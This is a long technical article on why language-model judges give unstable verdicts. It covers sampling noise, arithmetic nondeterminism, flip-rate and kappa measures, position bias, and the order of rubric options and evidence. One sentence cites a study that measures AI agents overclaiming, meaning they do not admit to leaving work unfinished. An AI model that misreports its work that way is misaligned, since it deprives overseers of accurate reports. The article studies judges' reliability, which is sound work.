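# Why Language-Model Judges Give Unstable Verdicts

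## How a language-model judge reaches a verdict and how its steadiness is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to grade work. The work may be another model's answer, a research report, a conference paper or a change to a program. The judge's verdict is a score, a choice between two answers, or a pass or fail. Developers use these verdicts to rank models on public leaderboards, train new models, and decide whether to accept automated work.

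The same language-model judge can pass a report on one run and fail it on the next, or change its choice when two answers swap positions. This instability has several explanations, which call for different remedies. To help distinguish them, this section describes how a judge reaches a verdict and the few numbers people use to describe its steadiness.

The practice in its present form dates from 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) named it "LLM-as-a-judge" and gave it its first systematic test. The paper compared the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 expert raters on open-ended chatbot answers. On comparisons without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

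### From prompt to verdict

A judge receives a single block of text, the prompt, which contains the task (usually the question that the work had to answer), the work itself, the grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer or a written grading scheme. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues published for comparing two answers instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the order or length of the answers sway it. The model must give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or, for a tie, C. The prompt doesn't specify how much weight each criterion carries. Neither does a similar template published three years later in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which instructs the model to rate an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning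 first and then one whole number.

The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Usually it picks at random, weighted by those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Commercial services still return varying text at temperature 0, even though a judge ought to repeat itself exactly at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, starts from this puzzle.

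The verdict is a single token near the end of a long series of picks, and each possible score has some probability of being picked. Suppose that when the model reaches the score, 4 has a probability of 55% and 3 has 45%. Taking the most likely token gives 4. Sampling gives 4 on some runs and 3 on nearly as many. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 3.55. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average with the most likely token on two sets of human-labelled answer pairs. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because the most likely token often produces ties. Many evaluators can't calculate this average because they see only the finished text. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, and most of those providers did not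 release token probabilities.

The explanation also affects the verdict, because it is part of the text the model is continuing when it gives the verdict. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-4o score single answers from RewardBench, one of their two datasets. The standard deviation of its score distribution, rescaled to 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 after one. They interpret this as the model committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty. A narrow spread after an explanation is therefore weak evidence of a settled judgment, since another run with a different explanation might produce an equally narrow spread around a different score.

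Last, a program has to extract the verdict from the text, and this step can fail badly. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) searched free text for the verdict and could not parse about 24% of one judge's replies. The model had got stuck repeating itself and hit the length limit before it reached a verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to an unusually small allowance for reasoning. Requiring replies to have separate fields for the explanation and the verdict almost eliminated the failures. An evaluator who counts unreadable replies as fails will record instability that has nothing to do with how the model judges.

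### Pairwise, pointwise and rubric judging

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers in one prompt and picks the better one, while in pointwise judging it scores one answer alone. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems under comparison (10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), and the winner of a pair may still be bad. Pointwise scores can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. But a pointwise verdict cannot depend on rival answers or their order, because the prompt doesn't include them. The method in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) relies on this property. The verdict may still depend on the order of material within a single piece of work, or within a list of findings about it.

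Rubric judging breaks the question of how good a work is into smaller questions. A rubric is a written grading scheme, and a criterion is one item in it that a judge can check separately, such as "the report gives a source for every figure". In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which assign one score across several criteria, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion independently. Their software sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, and the judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" with a sentence or two of evidence. In each call, the judge decides only whether the work satisfies one concrete requirement, which is also the task that *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) sets its judges.

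A formula called an aggregation rule then combines the results for individual criteria into one score. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, an annotator gives each criterion a weight, and the score is the weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight. A report that passes criteria weighing 3 and 2 and fails one weighing 1 scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, so a listed fault subtracts from the score. A judge that gives an overall verdict without an aggregation rule still has to combine everything in the prompt, but nobody has written down how.

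### Wobble and skew

A person who weighs 70 kg steps on two bathroom scales five times each. The first shows 68, 71, 70, 72 and 69, and the second shows 73 every time. The first scale has random variation, meaning that its readings differ on identical input, but they average 70. The second has a systematic bias, a shift in one direction, so averaging more readings still gives 73. An owner who tested the second scale only by stepping on it again would wrongly conclude that it was accurate, because its readings always agree.

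*CyclicJudge* (2026) gives the same split as a formula for the error in an average score. The noise terms shrink as the evaluation uses more test scenarios, more answers per scenario and more judges. The judge-bias term changes only with the number of different judges. It measures bias relative to the panel of available judges, so it leaves out any bias they all share.

Random variation and bias can also be mistaken for each other. A judge that tends to favour whichever answer comes first will look very consistent if the order stays fixed, but if the order is shuffled between runs, this bias will make some verdicts flip, which looks like noise.

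### The measures

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the flip rate as 1 minus the share of the most common verdict when a judge grades the same item many times. If a judge passes a report on 43 runs of 50 and fails it on 7, the flip rate is 1 − 43/50, or 14%. It cannot exceed 50% when the choice is pass or fail, or about 67% when a tie is a third option. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so the study's flip rates may reflect position effects as well as noise.

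Ayyagari uses "flip rate" for a different quantity, the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs that split 8 to 2 have a flip rate of 20% by Yagubyan's definition and 36% by Ayyagari's (16 of the 45 possible pairs), so the two papers' figures can't be compared directly. An average flip rate also doesn't show whether the flips are spread over many items or concentrated in a few. Ayyagari therefore reports separately how many items the judge ever changes its verdict on, and how often runs disagree on those items. A judge that changes its verdict on 10% of items, with 40% disagreement on them, has the same 4% average as one that does so on 20% of items with 20% disagreement. The first judge is consistent on more items but much closer to a coin toss on the rest.

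Test-retest reliability is how closely a judge's verdicts on a whole set of items agree when it judges the set again. Norman and colleagues compute it with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, can compare more than two runs, and equals 1 when every run gives the same verdicts.

Two measures describe order effects in pairwise judging. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Position bias is |P(first wins) − 0.5|, the distance between the share of wins that go to the answer shown first and the half it should get when every pair appears in both orders. Judges with the same flip rate can have different position biases. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts, and its choice changes on 20 pairs. If it chose the first answer both times on all 20, the first answer has 120 wins out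 of 200 and the position bias is 0.1. If it chose the first answer both times on 10 of them and the second answer both times on the other 10, the first answer has 100 wins and the bias is 0, though the flip rate is still 20%. Ties can also inflate the measured bias, because a judge that declares many ties gives the first answer fewer than half the wins even if it favors neither position.

A judge can give highly repeatable verdicts and still be biased. On MT-Bench, the question set from the 2023 paper, Norman and colleagues measured a test-retest reliability of 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. That was the highest of any judge they re-ran, but the model also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges, at 0.192.

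Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The raters can be a judge and a person, two judges, or two runs of one judge. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pass 80 of 100 items and agree on 80 of the 100. Two raters who each passed 80% of items at random would both pass an item 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each rater had passed only 50 items and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.6.

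The difference between raw agreement and kappa is easy to exaggerate. Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement on MT-Bench with a kappa of about 0.48, but the kappa formula gives about 0.78 when chance agreement is about a third, as they estimate. The mismatch probably arises because their raw figure leaves out items that people called ties, while their kappa includes them. The gap is small in *Rubricon* (2026), where eight runs of GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2% of rubric criteria, with a mean kappa of 0.943.

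### A report with five findings

Suppose a reviewer reads a report and writes down five findings, each scored out of 5. Three are favourable and score 5, one is middling and scores 3, and one is a serious fault and scores 1. A judge must use these findings to give the report one overall score out of 5, where 4 or more is a pass.

Two careful people could disagree here without either making a mistake, because the findings are mixed and the instructions do not state how to combine them. Someone who cares about general quality sees mostly top marks, but someone who has to act on the report may think one serious fault is enough to fail it. Even the plain average, 3.8, is close to the cutoff.

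A verdict is unstable if it changes without new information about the report or a change in the question. For example, the same judge might get the same prompt twice and pass the report only once. A pass might also become a fail when the serious fault moves from the bottom of the list to the top, or when someone rewords a finding without changing its meaning or swaps one closing pleasantry for another. Raising the fault's score from 1 to 4 does add information about the report, and an instruction that any serious fault means a fail changes the question. The verdict should be able to change in both cases, since a judge that always gave the same verdict would be useless. Disagreement between two different judges is a separate matter, which Yagubyan treats as its own layer of unreliability, apart from noise, bias and sensitivity to the prompt.

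The cutoff can exaggerate small changes in score and hide large ones. A change from 4.1 to 3.9 turns a pass into a fail, but a change from 3.5 to 2 doesn't affect the verdict because both scores fail. A judge can therefore have a high flip rate on this report even if its scores barely change, and a low flip rate on a worse report even if its scores vary widely.

A case like this one has four possible explanations. The verdict may vary at random, in which case the evaluator can run the prompt several times and take the majority. It may depend on the order, the wording or a closing remark. Rerunning the same prompt would then repeat the bias, so the evaluator has to control the presentation. There may be no right overall verdict on mixed findings, in which case it makes sense to judge separate criteria and state a rule for combining them. Or this particular judge may be weak, and a better one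 would give a stable verdict on the same five findings.

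## The case that instability is random variation

The simplest explanation for an unstable verdict is chance. Each run of a judge draws one verdict from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ even though neither the report nor the judge has changed. If this explanation is right, it is a mistake to treat a single verdict as the judge's fixed assessment, and the remedy is to report the distribution.

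Yagubyan takes this view, defining an evaluation as a random mapping from a question, its answers, a prompt and the judge's settings to a verdict, and recommends treating a single run as a preliminary estimate. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes the related point that a one-word verdict doesn't show whether the judge was confident or nearly tied. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the total probability of all the tokens that mean yes by the total for yes and no. A judge at 51% and a judge at 99% will both usually return "yes".

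### Why identical calls differ

Most of the variation is deliberate, because developers usually run models with some randomness switched on. At a temperature of T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100%. The judge in the earlier example had a 55% chance of giving a 4 and a 45% chance of giving a 3. Those chances stay the same at temperature 1, become 60% and 40% at 0.5, and become 73% and 27% at 0.2. The same setting applies to every word of the judge's explanation, which affects the score.

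At temperature 0 the software makes no random choices, so any remaining variation must come from the arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

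The order of addition changes because servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A judge's verdict can therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines and *LLM-42* (2026) both give this explanation. Thinking Machines also showed that a common theory, that the order varies because the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gave identical results every time.

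These rounding differences are tiny, and they change the text only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. But a long explanation contains many near-ties, and once one word differs, the rest of the text can differ too. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer.

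Thinking Machines then forced the software to add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. The fix slows the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% there. People who run their own judge can therefore make its verdicts exactly repeatable, but each verdict would still be a single draw from those the judge could have given.

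Some variation at temperature 0 appears systematic. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and no sampling, and the verdicts differed on 22% of 279 cases. Of the changed verdicts, 28 moved from taking a side to "Conflicting", and only 5 moved the other way. This looks more like systematic bias than noise, so changing the host may have an effect similar to slightly changing the judge.

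### How often verdicts flip

Yagubyan ran the most detailed repeated-trial study, with 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, writing, maths and ethics. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each task had two answers, one from GPT-4o mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. At temperature 1, each judge compared the two answers 50 times and scored each answer alone from 1 to 10, also 50 times.

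On average, 13.6% of a judge's pairwise verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same task. This flip rate varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o mini had a median flip rate of 4% and never changed its verdict on 8 tasks, while GPT-4.1 mini had a median of 6% and never changed its verdict on 10. But each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 tasks (28%), and GPT-4.1 mini reached 56% on a reasoning task where its most common verdict was a tie.

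When the judges scored the two answers separately, the average gap was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher across all 29 tasks. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose produces a winner even when the answers barely differ. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 between runs, so a single 8 against a single 9 is weak evidence that one answer is better.

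That conclusion probably goes too far. The significance test would miss real differences that favour one model's answer on some tasks and the other's on the rest. With 50 scores per answer and a standard deviation of 0.60, noise alone would produce an average gap of only about 0.1, so many pairs probably did differ a little in the judge's scoring. If a judge chose by drawing one noisy score for each answer, it would reverse a true gap of 0.36 about a third of the time. The pairwise verdicts were steadier than that, perhaps because reading two answers side by side cancels some of the noise that affects both.

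Yagubyan also asked how many runs a majority vote needs. In random subsets of the 50 runs, a single run matched the 50-run verdict 86.6% of the time. Three runs reached 90%, and 11 reached 95%. If every task had the same 13.6% flip rate, three runs would have been enough for 95%. The average task needs more because flips cluster on close calls. Three runs gave 95% on the 14 steadiest tasks, but the other 15 needed 15 runs to reach 90% and didn't reach 95% even with 50. A majority vote recovers only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

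These figures don't carry over directly to ordinary judging. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, as a stress test. Both judges are small, come from one company and are now old. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position may have caused some of the flips. At temperature 0 the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the service's arithmetic. But a repeatable judge that always picked the first answer would also flip on about half its runs if the order were shuffled, and the verdict on one task flipped 50% of the time at temperature 0. The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o mini wrote, so the two explanations can't be separated using its tables.

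Ayyagari removed this ambiguity by keeping the answers in a fixed order and giving four newer judges exactly the same prompts ten times at temperature 0. The share of pairs of runs that disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. The prompts were identical, so this variation can't come from presentation. The true rates may be higher, because the service could have returned some stored replies instead of running the judge again. On items where a judge's verdict changed at all, 34% to 40% of pairs of runs disagreed for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many items had inconsistent verdicts.

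Other recent measurements fall in a similar range. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the prompt was repeated at temperature 0 or a random string was added to it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished. The model judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them.

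Older open-weight judges did much worse. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three such judges three times each with moderate sampling and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement across its own runs. By convention, 0.8 counts as good agreement. When the judges assessed whether a news summary was factually consistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On pairwise comparisons of chatbot conversations, the best of the three, Qwen3, reached only 0.56 and gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

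Haldar and Hockenmaier also checked the verdicts on summaries against human labels. A majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a typical single run, which is good evidence that noise caused some of the errors. When they turned sampling off, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and they infer a trade-off between repeatability and accuracy. The evidence for that trade-off is weak, because the drop was no larger than the normal variation between runs. The result does suggest that a repeatable verdict is no more accurate than a typical sampled one.

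The amount of noise also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had a model mark the same physics work repeatedly at temperature 0. On 1,151 structured questions, 89% to 94% of the marks were identical across five runs, and most of the others differed by a single mark. On essays marked out of 20, about 10% of the marks were identical across runs. Randomness in the computation can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of small disturbance has a much larger effect when the judge has to weigh an essay as a whole than when the marking scheme settles the answer.

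If a judge's errors are random, they should largely cancel over many items. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran the standard judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the requests, but the total score moved by only about one point. This fits the random explanation well, though a judge with a consistent bias would also produce a stable total.

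### Scores that contradict comparisons

Judges can also contradict themselves across different questions. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied two kinds of contradiction. In the first, a judge gives answer A a higher score than answer B but prefers B when it compares them directly. In the second, its preferences are circular, so that it prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C. The second kind also includes inconsistent ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. *TrustJudge* attributes the first kind to the information lost in whole-number scores, and the second to ambiguous tie verdicts.

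With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scores conflicted with the comparison in 23.3% of pairs. That figure includes pairs where both answers got the same score but one won the comparison. Such cases are bound to be common on a five-point scale, and many reflect rounding more than real contradiction. Circular preferences or inconsistent ties appeared in 15.2% of sets of five answers, but each set contains ten possible trios, so the rate for any one trio is much lower. Most of these violations involved ties, partly because the standard method compares each pair in both orders and records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree.

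TrustJudge replaces the judge's single verdict with the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdicts. For scores, it has the judge mark on a 100-point scale, averages the possible marks weighted by their probabilities, and converts the average back to a five-point scale. Two answers that would both have received a 3 can then get different scores.

For comparisons, one version of the method adds up the probabilities from both orders. Suppose in one order the judge gives A a 60% chance of winning, B 30% and a tie 10%. In the other order it gives A 35%, B 50% and a tie 15%. The standard method records a tie because the two orders have different winners. Adding the probabilities gives A 95, B 80 and a tie 25, so A wins narrowly.

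These changes cut the conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%, and the circles and inconsistent ties from 15.2% to 4.4%. An older method called G-Eval, which also weights scores by probability, had already brought the conflicts down to 15.8%, so that weighting accounts for nearly all of the reduction in conflicts. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining scores from judges, also did better with probability-weighted scores. Its rank correlation with the target ratings was 0.26 using only single scores, 0.31 using only probability-weighted ones and 0.37 using both.

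TrustJudge reads these probabilities after the judge has written one particular explanation, so a full picture of the spread still requires several runs.

### Why a cutoff magnifies small noise

Small variation in a judge's scores can produce large variation in its pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a judge's scores for a report are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 4.0 is a pass. If the mean score is 4.05, one-sixth of a standard deviation above the cutoff, the report passes 57% of the time. If p is the chance of a pass, the chance that one of two runs passes and the other fails is 2p(1 − p), which here is 2 × 0.57 × 0.43, or about 49%.

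| Mean score | Chance of a pass | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3.80 | 25% | 38% |
| 4.05 | 57% | 49% |
| 4.30 | 84% | 27% |
| 4.60 | 98% | 4% |

The noise in the scores is the same in every row, and only the distance from the cutoff changes. The first row corresponds to the report with five mixed findings, if the judge's scores centre on the plain average of 3.8. That report would fail three times out of four, and two runs would still disagree 38% of the time.

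Near the cutoff, even a much steadier judge helps little. Halving the standard deviation to 0.15 only lowers the disagreement at a mean of 4.05 from 49% to 47%. Averaging scores from several runs works in principle, but at the original standard deviation, a report with that mean would need about 98 runs for the average to pass 95% of the time. A report with a mean of 4.3 would need three.

The calculation assumes that scores can take decimal values, as they do when a rule averages several criteria. A judge that gives whole numbers has the same problem when it is about equally likely to give a 3 or a 4. If the chance of a 4 is 55% and the chance of a 3 is 45%, two runs disagree on the verdict 49.5% of the time.

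Noise of this size can also hide a bias. Suppose moving the serious fault to the top of the list lowers a report's mean score from 4.05 to 3.95, and so lowers its chance of passing from 57% to 43%. That is a large effect, but an evaluator who counted passes would need about 220 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With five or ten runs, the effect of the order would look like more random variation.

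## The case that verdicts follow the order of presentation

A second explanation is that much of the instability in verdicts comes from judges responding in a repeatable way to the prompt's layout. Running the same prompt again can't reveal this effect because the layout stays the same. The effect looks like noise only when the layout changes between evaluations.

Order can affect a verdict when a judge compares two answers, reads the list of options or criteria in a rubric, or weighs the pieces of evidence in a single report. Research has produced the most evidence for pairs of answers, but those results don't necessarily apply to a report with five findings, where the judge isn't choosing a winner.

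### Two answers in one prompt

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed *Judging the Judges* to separate order effects from noise. They gave 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families pairs of answers from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, and collected over 150,000 verdicts. On a sample of pairs, they ran each prompt three times at temperature 1 to see how often a judge repeated its own choice. They then compared each judge's verdicts under the two answer orders across the full set. They also scored each judge's preference for position, from −1 (always picks the first answer) to +1 (always picks the second). The first two columns of figures below are for MT-Bench.

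| Judge | Repeated its choice | Kept its choice after a swap | Lean on MT-Bench | Lean on DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 82% | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 82% | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89% | 57% | +0.18 | +0.75 |

GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence. It almost never changed its choice when the prompt stayed the same, but changed it on 24% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so noise can't be the cause. Noise explains more of the changes for other judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96% consistency across repeated runs means that on about 12% of prompts, one run out of three gave a different verdict, so two runs of an identical prompt would disagree about 8% of the time. Its choice changed on 18% of swapped pairs, so noise could account for a little under half of those changes.

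Position bias also depended on the task. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 was almost neutral and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was neutral, but on DevBench GPT-4 favoured the first answer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the second. Claude 3 Haiku kept its choice on only 23% of DevBench pairs when the order was swapped, and most of its changes favoured the answer shown second.

Shi and colleagues found that position matters most when the two answers are close in quality, and that the length of the question, answers and prompt barely matters. The finding about quality is plausible, but their measure partly guarantees it. They estimated the quality gap from the judges' own win rates, and if a verdict changed when the answers were swapped, they counted the pair as half a win for each side. A model with a 90% win rate can therefore have changed verdicts on at most 20% of its pairs. If the verdict changed on every pair,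 the measured gap would be zero, however much the answers differed in quality.

Norman and colleagues better support a broader claim, that position matters more when the judge finds the choice hard. They compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a harder set of questions whose answers are objectively right or wrong. Across 17 judges, the average position flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. The rate fell to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench.

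That study produced about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, all at temperature 0. It switched off built-in reasoning where the provider allowed this and limited it to 128 tokens in the two Gemini Pro models, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length before answering. Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the most repeatable verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had both high test-retest reliability (0.988) and a large position bias (0.125). Norman and colleagues call this combination a consistency–bias paradox.

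The reported position bias figures look too high. If every verdict picks a winner, a pair where the same answer wins in both orders gives each position one win, so position bias can't exceed half the position flip rate. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, which limits its bias to about 0.095, but its reported bias is 0.192. The reported bias exceeds this limit for 9 of the 17 judges with both measurements. The most likely reason is ties, which can inflate the measure. About a fifth of Qwen's pairs would have to be ties in both orders to produce its reported figure. The measure is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show which position a judge favoured.

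The flip rates don't have this problem, and they show the same combination. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.979 but changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. Someone who only reran the original prompts would have concluded that it was one of the most dependable judges in the study.

Other studies of pairs differ on which position judges favour. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, they favoured the first answer. When shown each pair in both orders, the judges picked whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. They gave the same verdict both times in only 64.8% of comparisons, so the remaining 16% must have involved a tie in one order. The preference for the first answer was stronger when judges assessed relevance than naturalness, and stronger in English, Norwegian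 and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

On pairs of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. GPT-4o mini picked the second in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a much weaker lean, at 68 and 38. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o mini strongly preferred the first answer, with "A" winning 21 of 29 tasks. But that paper also uses "A" for the answers that GPT-4o mini wrote, so the judge may have preferred those answers rather than the first position.

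Newer judges may be less sensitive to position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in five language-model judges from 2026 and concluded that the problem has almost disappeared in judges of that generation. That holds for Claude Opus 4.6 on chatbot answers, where Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.004, but not on research designs. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw, and Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects.

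*Tampered ML* also checked whether the judges were just guessing when they chose the original in only one of the two orders. A second model read the judge's explanation for each of these correct choices. The explanation identified the planted flaw in 92% of cases for Opus 4.6 and about 76% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. So the judges could detect the flaw, but whether it decided the verdict depended on the order. Order can apparently change the reasoning as well as the verdict, since several judges were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second, even when they chose correctly in both orders.

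### Options and criteria in a rubric

Order could still affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, because a written rubric is also a list. It usually gives the scores from 1 to 5 in order, each with a description, so choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether an option's place in the list affects how often a judge picks it. They put the five options in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignores position would pick each position 20% of the time.

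The six judges, all open-weight models, favored different positions. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. All six received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias must come from the model, not the rubric.

Five of the six judges favoured one position more strongly with two options than with five, perhaps because a middling piece of work fits neither of two descriptions well. With two options, Gemma 3 27B picked its favoured position about 59% of the time. This matters for pass-or-fail grading, which also offers only two options.

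Xu and colleagues found another order effect when one prompt asked for scores on several criteria. They rotated the criteria and found that a criterion's score depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests. For example, Qwen3.5 9B rated how engaging stories were on a five-point scale. Its scores were 0.52 points above their average when this criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. The largest gap for any criterion was 0.80 points.

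Gaps of this size are large compared with the noise in scores. In the earlier table of cutoffs, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, a mean of 4.6 gave a 98% chance of passing. Lowering that mean by 0.77, the difference between the first and fourth positions in the story example, would reduce the chance to about 29%. But position may not be the only cause. The judges wrote their scores one after another in the listed order, without explanations, so each score may also have depended on earlier ones.

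The order of the options in a rubric can also change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question, first with the options in their usual order and then with scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and dataset. For GPT-OSS-120B, it changed on 21% to 38%, even though that judge had almost no overall position bias. They attribute this to variation on individual answers that cancels out in the average. Ties may also contribute, because a judge that gives whole-number scores in one fixed order will often give two answers the same top score, while averages over ten orders usually separate them.

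In the same study, averaging over ten different orders brought the judges' scores closer to those of human raters. Running the usual order ten times produced only 8% of that improvement, which is unsurprising at temperature 0 because repeated runs barely differ.

### Evidence within one report

The order of findings in a report is harder to study, because moving a finding can change how the whole text reads. In the closest experiments, models weigh evidence for a claim, which is similar to grading but not the same. Most of these experiments show primacy, meaning that the first evidence counts for more, though some show recency, where the last evidence does.

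In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the same ten experimental results about a biological hypothesis in different orders and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. One result was highly relevant and supported the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral. The supporting result came first, fourth, seventh or tenth, while the others stayed in the same sequence. A model unaffected by order would give the same probability each time.

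Four of the seven models gave the strong result more weight when it came first. The effect was largest in a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained to output a probability without writing any text. If this model gave a probability of 50% when the strong result came later, it would give about 56% when the result came first. The original Qwen3 without reasoning would move from 50% to 54%. Claude Opus 5 and a version of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering gave the strong result slightly less weight when it came first, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 48%. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. These shifts are small and would matter mainly near a cutoff.

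Writing out the reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by a similar amount in the original Qwen3 and the trained version. This removed most of the original's primacy, but the trained version had little primacy to begin with and ended up with slight recency. Reasoning therefore seems to shift the preference towards later evidence, which doesn't always make a model more neutral. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning isn't a cure for position bias. When GPT-OSS-20B scored stories, its preference for certain positions in the rubric weakened as reasoning effort went from low to medium, then strengthened slightly at high.

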